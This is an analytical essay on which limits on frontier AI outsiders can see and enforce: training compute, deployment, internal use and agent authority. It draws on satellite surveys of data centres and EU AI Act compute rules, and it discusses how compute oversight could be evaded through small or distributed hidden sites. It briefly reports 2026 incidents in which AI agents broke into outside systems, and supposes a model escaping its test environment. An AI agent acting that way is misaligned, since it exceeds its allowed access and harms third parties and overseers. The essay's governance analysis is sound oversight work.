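# Which limits on AI can outsiders see and enforce? Training, deployment, internal use and agent authority

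## What can be limited, and what it takes to enforce a limit

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, draft laws and voluntary agreements that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The debate became more specific in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must be able to step in when AI goes awry and that independent experts must have oversight, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors,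 and some control over the pace of the whole field.

Nobody can enforce a goal like "keep control" or "slow down" until legislators turn it into a limit on something specific. Most proposals limit one of four things: how much computation goes into training a model, which models a developer offers to the public, how the developer uses models inside its own organisation, or how much authority people give AI agents. The last three have no natural unit, but a law can still allow more or less of each.

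### The four quantities

Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the process takes. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Picture a company that wants a better chatbot and runs a hall full of chips on text, day and night, for three months. The total is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

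A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Analysts usually measure chips against Nvidia's H100, which performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. Because companies own a mixture of hardware, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A training run on 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed uses about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the percentage of peak speed, could conclude only that the run used less than about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

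Public deployment means offering a model to customers or the public through an app, a programming interface that other software can call, or published weights, which are the numbers set during training. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply to someone asking for a recipe. With an app or programming interface, the model usually stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, the model has open weights, and other people can run inference without the developer.

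Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside its organisation, including models that it never releases. For example, an engineer at an AI company might have an unreleased model write the test code for the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and distinguish it from development, in which staff are still building the tool and it does no work yet. They explain that a regulator might care more about internal deployment than about the public product because companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or the ability to launch training runs. The same underlying model can therefore pose quite different risks inside and outside the company.

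The fourth quantity is delegated authority, the set of actions an AI agent may take on someone's behalf without further approval. AI agents are systems that take actions through tools, accounts or other software with limited human direction. A traveller limits delegated authority by letting an assistant book any train under £80 but requiring it to ask before booking a more expensive one. A company does the same by letting its coding agent read the customer database but not delete it.

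Training, deployment, internal use and agent authority overlap in practice. If an agent launches a training run inside a laboratory, the run involves internal use, delegated authority and training compute, and a rule about any one of them may miss what matters in the others.

### Seeing a breach and stopping it

Observability is the extent to which outsiders can learn a quantity without relying on the organisation's word. Enforceability is whether anyone can detect a breach, attribute it, stop it and penalise it. Observability helps with enforcement, but a limit can be easy to observe and hard to enforce, or the reverse.

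How easy a breach is to see doesn't determine how easy it is to stop. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts downloaded files with hijacked chips. Once people have downloaded a paper or a model's weights, they can copy and reshare them at almost no cost, even if the original host takes them down. If someone published a model in violation of a law, the whole world could see the breach within the hour, but a regulator who knew the culprit's name and address still could not recall the copies. When a hacker secretly runs computations on somebody else's chips, the owner may not notice for weeks. But whoever possesses the chips controls their power supply and network connection, so the owner can easily remove the intruder after spotting the intrusion, perhaps from odd energy use.

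Arms-control specialists worked through this problem long before AI. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, held that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He put the question to a wider audience in 1961, in an article called "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, went back to it forty years later. Applied to AI, the reasoning gives a chain of five steps that every limit must pass:

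1. The rule defines the quantity clearly enough that two people would agree on whether an act breaks it.
2. Someone detects the breach.
3. Someone attributes it to a person or organisation, with evidence that others accept.
4. Someone with both the power and the means stops it.
5. The penalty costs enough to deter the next violator.

Limits on AI are often hard to define. Several proposals would ban or pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether this would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results, and doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular. Lorica is openly sceptical of new regulation, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that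 view. Roberts describes the same problem in arms control. A country has either tested a nuclear weapon or it hasn't, but treaties on biological weapons permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, and the line between the two is unclear.

Even "deployment" depends on who defines it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the European Union's AI Act may cover models they never release. But under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, enforcement would begin only when a company releases a model externally, on Kwon and Casper's reading. Training compute is easier to define because it is a number.

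Detection can be difficult because regulators need information to oversee a company, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it, as Kwon and Casper point out in the case of internal use. Regulators must also attribute a violation to a developer, and finding the data centre may not be enough, because it may host many customers' work. The evidence then has to convince people who would rather not act on it. Iklé wanted it to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts gives an example of evidence that fell short, the "Yellow Rain" allegations of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to persuade many of its own allies.

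To stop a breach, a regulator needs legal authority as well as the practical means. In November 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the United Kingdom's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Another gap on the list concerns irreversible releases, for which the regulator would have to use such powers before the release.

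Deterrence lends itself to a little arithmetic. Say a breach is worth G to a developer, and there is a probability p that the regulator detects it, attributes it and makes the case stick. If that happens, the developer loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average the breach pays whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pF, so the fine deters only if

F > G(1 − p)/p

With p at 0.9, a fine of a little over one-ninth of the gain is enough. With p at 0.1, it has to exceed nine times the gain. Since p is the chance of detecting a breach multiplied by the chance of attributing it, a regulator that detects four breaches in five and can attribute half of those has a p of only 0.4. Iklé worried about the case where F is zero. A response that only restores the earlier situation leaves the violator no worse off for having tried, or, as he put it from the cheater's side, "heads you lose, tails we're even".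 The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that regulators can take the gain back. A company that breaks a limit on training may lose the model but keep what its staff learned from the run.

### Who might see a breach, and by which route

Outsiders get information about an AI company through direct observation, compelled disclosure or voluntary disclosure. In direct observation, they see or measure something themselves. Compelled disclosure is what the law requires the company to report, with a penalty for silence or falsehood. Voluntary disclosure is what the company chooses to report. Only direct observation fully meets the definition of observability, because both kinds of disclosure rely on the company's word, though the threat of a penalty makes compelled disclosure more credible.

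Outsiders learned by two of these routes that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gave the delay as "more than a month", according to techtrenches.dev's blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei's essay of 30 November put it at six weeks or more, from November to January. The blogger concludes that nobody outside could check this, since no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, but still believes there was some delay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That level of trust seems right for a compelled disclosure that nobody can audit.

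Six kinds of outsider might learn of a breach, and what they can see differs greatly. Regulators depend heavily on what companies report. The US federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, while states such as California and New York have passed compulsory ones, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on voluntary cooperation, which the Commons committee says does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents.

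Customers and independent researchers can observe a public model by using it. Their complaints and experiments, together with press coverage and attention from competitors, make up most of the signals that Kwon and Casper associate with external release. Outsiders have nothing comparable when a model stays inside the company.

Suppliers can help monitor AI developers, most obviously compute providers, the firms that rent out computing capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) presents them as a possible "first line of detection" for governments that otherwise rely on self-reporting, and warns that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but finding out what the customer does with them would take monitoring that raises privacy concerns. A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider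 to observe its computing use.

Employees know the most, but outsiders learn from them only when they speak, and contracts and money can discourage them from speaking. Some speak anyway. On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff explained to MPs why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

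Intelligence services are the classic direct observers. Cold War negotiators used the phrase "national technical means" for methods that included satellite reconnaissance. What a service learns this way may be hard to use in public, for the reasons the Yellow Rain affair showed.

Engineers and policy researchers have also proposed ways to observe AI activity where outsiders can see little. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around an AI chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it is running. Recomputation means re-running a sample of declared work on trusted hardware to check that the declaration is true. For agents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The least technical proposal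 is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

### A hypothesis to test

A reasonable first guess is that outsiders can see training and public deployment more easily than internal use and delegated authority. Training leaves physical traces. Sastry and colleagues describe AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields, and calculate that 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Public deployment is visible because customers have to be able to find the product. Internal use and delegated authority seem largely hidden, because internal use happens inside companies and delegated authority is set in account settings and permission files.

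There are reasons to doubt each half. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that a data centre might be underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal which models it hosts. They add that running a single copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, which makes copies hard to track after release. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents can keep more detailed records of their activities than a human agent would, although visibility into what they do is limited today.

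Ten cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test the guess. Three concern computation: Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, the European Union's training-compute threshold, and chips that report their location or workload. The cases on public deployment are the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the spread of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights. Those on internal use are the 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents, California's reporting law SB 53, and the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The last two cases are signed payment mandates, which limit what agents may spend, and identity and cloud permissions, which limit what they may reach. The questions for each case are what outsiders could observe, when, through whom, and what they could then have stopped.

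## Finding large data centres from outside: Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the AI industry, keeps a public directory of large AI data centres. It estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of each one, mostly from sources that anyone can consult or buy.

By November 2026 Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The largest site by power is Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW). The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's company xAI.

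### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch usually first learns of a data centre from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a commercial database. It learned of new Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, from a *New York Times* report. Its analysts knew little more than the county, so they searched satellite images of it for newly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found there with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

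From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the owner and the building plans. Generator capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power, but it is less reliable at the largest sites, where companies increasingly install less backup.

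The cooling equipment matters most for the estimate, because the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat and something has to remove it. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst who can count the units and their fans in a sharp photograph can then calculate:

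IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and other IT equipment)

This requires Epoch to guess the type of chip, usually from its estimates of what the owner bought in the previous quarter. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

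Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the construction of that data centre almost month by month. Land clearing began on 28 February 2025. A picture from 8 September showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *xAI's Colossus 2*, reported its own count of 119 chillers as of 22 August and the same 200 MW. By 19 October the gas turbines that power the site from just over the state line in Mississippi looked connected, and Epoch estimates that the first cluster of computers was working around then. By June 2026 Epoch's estimate had reached 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and it projects 1,531 MW for early 2027.

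Epoch's headline number seems to start from SpaceX's own disclosure. SpaceX described the clusters in its S-1 filing, the US form of a prospectus, and the filing's figures for processor power add up to about 830 MW. Epoch multiplies such figures by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment, which gives 946 MW. Without the filing, an outsider could still have estimated the power from the pictures, where the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. Those estimates are about 5 to 10% lower, which is close enough for most regulatory purposes.

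Other sites also support modest confidence in the model. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate for one building's cooling towers almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as a known number of chips, its cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model on the same figures, so this range overstates its accuracy. A more cautious analysis suggests that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

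Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, an absurd figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, so a lack of visible cooling does not rule out a large AI data centre. Epoch expects such designs to become less viable as chips run hotter.

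### Checking company announcements against pictures

Satellite images are also useful for showing when companies overstate their capacity. Before Colossus 2 grew to its present size, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared claims of a gigawatt of capacity with imagery that suggested only 350 MW of cooling.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study whose author had also worked on Epoch's directory, compares a company's announcements with satellite images more systematically. It follows a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, a Gulf construction firm, was building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete,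 but a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it had moved the date for the first phase to December 2026.

In Ajman, less had been built than was announced. A regulator should worry more about a company that builds more than it admits, and the study includes an example from Memphis. In 2024 the authorities there offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, the company's first large site in the city. Campaigners commissioned a flight over the site, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent turbines, and a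 satellite picture from October showed 12.

Outsiders detected that breach, attributed it and got it stopped, which is most of what enforcement requires. They did not need to know what the turbines were powering. It helped that the permit limited the number of turbines, that anyone could count them from an aeroplane, and that the site had one known operator.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of chips. The Federation's study partly agrees. It recommends imagery for following construction, which changes the landscape for months, but finds it poorly suited to monitoring a finished site, where staff cars may be the only visible activity. It also questions whether analysts could reliably find data centres without some earlier indication of where to look.

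### What share of the world's chips can be found

Epoch surveys a sample of large sites, so anyone who hopes to enforce a limit on all of them needs to know how much the survey covers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, studied whether governments could enforce an international agreement on AI by controlling the hardware. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, puts the surveyed sites at 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about three million. Epoch has since widened its survey, and on 6 November 2026 it estimated that the survey covered 45% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the total is uncertain.

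Ownership is much easier to trace than location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies the company that owns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%. These are probably counted in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses for capacity. Epoch estimates total sales from the earnings reports of chip makers such as Nvidia, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. This is feasible because a few companies own most of the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

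Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't cover which country the chips are in, according to its *FAQ*, and an American company may well build data centres abroad. Chips also enter the accounts when their maker records a sale, perhaps to a firm that assembles servers, so weeks or months can pass before they run anywhere.

That leaves 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Epoch assigns 1.12 million of them to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller cloud firms, government-backed projects, research laboratories and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. The bound is loose, because a million chips would be enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 each.

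### How detection fails as sites get smaller

Outsiders have to rely more on physical signs to find unannounced data centres, and these signs are weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of facility, using the rule of thumb that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside | If the owner hides nothing | If the owner conceals the site |
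|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Hard to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
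| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The sharpest change is between the second and third rows. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but gives off as much heat as a very large building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those that size or smaller, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

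Electricity records have the same problem. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. Researchers estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, few enough that investigators could plausibly check each one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of other American businesses have loads of a similar size. Utilities would also have to cooperate, and they have no useful records of sites that generate their own power.

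The 10 MW threshold is uncertain because it comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range, or a little above it. The classifier's success on large sites also doesn't show how many ordinary factories it would wrongly flag if someone ran it over a whole country.

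Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. Their argument depends only on the direction of the trend, which seems secure because smaller sites have fewer employees who might talk, attract less press coverage and look more like other buildings.

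### A month at the edge of visibility

What could a developer train at a site that satellites can only just pick out? Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of peak speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site at the edge of satellite detection could reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, in about a month, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Californian law, in about 290 days. A 1,000-chip site, with a cooling plant like a supermarket's, would need about 290 days to reach the European threshold. All these times would halve at the speed Epoch gives for the H100 in the 8-bit number format, nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Epoch believes that most leading training runs use this format.

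None of this makes a secret run likely, because developers currently have commercial reasons to build enormous sites and publicise them. But the thresholds in force are already too low for satellites alone to police, and the problem will probably get worse. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a government that wanted to keep covering equally dangerous models would have to lower its threshold over time and look for smaller buildings.

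Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could also spread a large training run over many sites, each too small to attract notice. The countermeasures he rates most effective are chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, and traditional intelligence and police work.

Rahman's list and the rest of Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis rely more on people and records than on photographs. They divide enforcement into three tasks: finding hidden capacity, preventing the diversion of new chips, and preventing misuse of chips already under supervision. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds drop. Tracking new chips is more promising because few firms make the essential parts. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and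 one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a supervised building, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began, to find the chips already sold. The analysis covers technical feasibility, not whether states would accept such inspections. Proposals for chips that report their own location have similar aims.

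### Capacity without use

Even a complete map of the world's data centres would show only how much computing could happen in each. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, which until then had been available to the site's owner. This was a large change in who holds the means to train a frontier model, but a satellite picture from 15 June showed no major change at the site since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records the new user because Anthropic announced it, and assumes a start date of 1 June from the wording of the announcement.

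Where companies announce less about who uses a data centre, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks the name "speculative". Most large AI developers rent their chips, and the arrangement for any particular building is often secret. The ownership data credit rented chips to the cloud company, so they don't show who uses them either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate set of estimates, started in September 2026, of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates cover whole companies, whereas a legal threshold applies to a single model.

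Thermal images could narrow the gap slightly. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and claimed that it revealed activity inside in near real time. SatVu was describing its own product, but if the claim holds up, a regulator could tell a busy site from an idle one. However, chips give off heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

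Capacity does limit how much computation a site can do. With the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s running perfectly for a year could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, so an inspector could rule out that such a site had trained a 10^27 model in that time. For the largest sites, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40% of peak, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours and 10^26 in less than three days. Epoch's most recent picture of the site dates from 23 June 2026, and Epoch last updated the page on 12 August.

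SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, all use Colossus 2, so cutting its power would stop all three companies' work there. To stop only the training run that broke a limit, a regulator would need to know which company was training what, and would depend on the companies' records for that.

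## The European Union's training-compute threshold

Only the companies themselves hold the records of which company trained which model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report one figure from those records, the amount of computation that went into a model. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

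### How a number of operations becomes a legal duty

The Act imposes extra duties on developers that put general-purpose models "with systemic risk" on the market under their own name. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and their failures could do large-scale damage. The developers, which the Act calls providers, must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

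Capability is hard to measure, so legislators used training compute as a stand-in. As of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law allows developers to exceed this threshold but imposes extra duties on those that do.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, with examples, what counts toward a model's training compute. As a general rule, providers should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

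| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main pre-training run, fine-tuning and any other updating of the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that staff discard | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
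| Failed or exploratory experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learned by distillation | No |
| Training the reward models that score its answers | No |

The exclusion for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, matters most. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, keeps it in-house, and sells a small model that learned from it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the second figure counts towards the small model, so it falls below the threshold even though it inherits much of the large model's capability. Whether the Act covers the large model depends on how far it applies to internal use, a question that also arises with California's SB 53.

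Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins, because they reserve chips long before they start training. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. It must give the figure to two significant digits and describe its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run before it starts, which it could not do from satellite images.

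A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk. It has a better chance if it argues that its model is not among the most advanced. That standard rises as the field advances, so the argument might fail in 2025 but succeed in 2027 for a model of the same size.

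The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as one with systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so with a formal alert.

### The Commission's powers and its first use of them

Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill to examine their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by spring 2026 OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

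The Act now lets the Commission demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Under Article 101, a company that infringes the rules, refuses a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

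*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added practical detail in July. Evaluators may get the same access as the provider's employees, including to the model's weights, and may require the provider to switch off any logging that would track their work. In an urgent case, the European Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

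The fine is modest by the deterrence arithmetic given earlier. If the Commission had a one-in-ten chance of catching a company that failed to notify, a fine of 3% of turnover would deter the company only if it stood to gain less than about 0.33% of turnover. With a one-in-two chance, that limit would rise to 3%. A company that only wanted to avoid paperwork would probably comply, but one that expected a rival to overtake it during months of extra testing might not. The power to block a sale would probably deter such a company more, because it could lose the whole European market.

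The Commission first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first set covered developers' safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on sale. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects of either set.

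Accounts differ on who received what. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (11 October 2026) describes the Commission as reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's version is probably more reliable because it separates the two sets and explains why each company was on the list.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be among the recipients of the safety questions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed an investigation of both companies after their agents broke into outside systems. "Investigation" may overstate it, since Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*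 reports that both companies told the Commission about incidents before the public learned of them.

The case also raises the question of when the Act starts to apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. That position is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which a model's life begins with the main pre-training run. Punto Informatico suggests that such a broad reading of the Act could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

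### Who can check the figure

The provider declares its training compute to the regulator. It chooses the estimation method, and the estimate has to be accurate within 30% in its own "best judgement". An honest estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 is therefore compatible with a true total above the threshold. The allowance is reasonable for a forecast made before training starts, but it gives a provider near the threshold some room to report an estimate below it.

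The guidelines describe two ways of calculating the total. The first multiplies chips, time, peak speed and the share of peak achieved, as in the formula given earlier. The second works from the model itself. For many language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. Another 100 billion tokens, or 3% more, would put it over.

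Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how many tokens it was trained on. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't record the number of training tokens. The Commission is in much the same position when it evaluates a model. It can ask for the weights and for access to the computers that host the model, but those computers may not have been used for training. To check the token count or the hours of computing, it would have to ask for the training records, which the company wrote.

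Energy use offers a rough check on declared training compute. Providers must include energy consumption in the documentation they keep for the regulator, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes an H100 about 6.9 million chip-hours, which uses roughly 7 gigawatt-hours at about 1 MW per 1,000 chips. If a company declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used three times that much electricity, the regulator would have reason to question the declared figure. The electricity supplier would also have its own record of the bill.

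Independent researchers estimate training compute, and in June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It uses whatever a developer has disclosed about chips, time or data, and otherwise infers the total from similar models, so its estimates for closed models can be rough. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three either way would be good enough to show that a model at 10^26 had passed the European threshold, but not to show whether a model at 1.2 × 10^25 had.

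Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training in place of a count of operations when it considers designating a model. An outsider's rough estimate could therefore help the Commission designate a model that its developer had not reported.

The engineers who ran the training are the most likely to expose a false compute figure. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for them and added 38 staff to its AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

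### Whether 10^25 still picks out the most capable models

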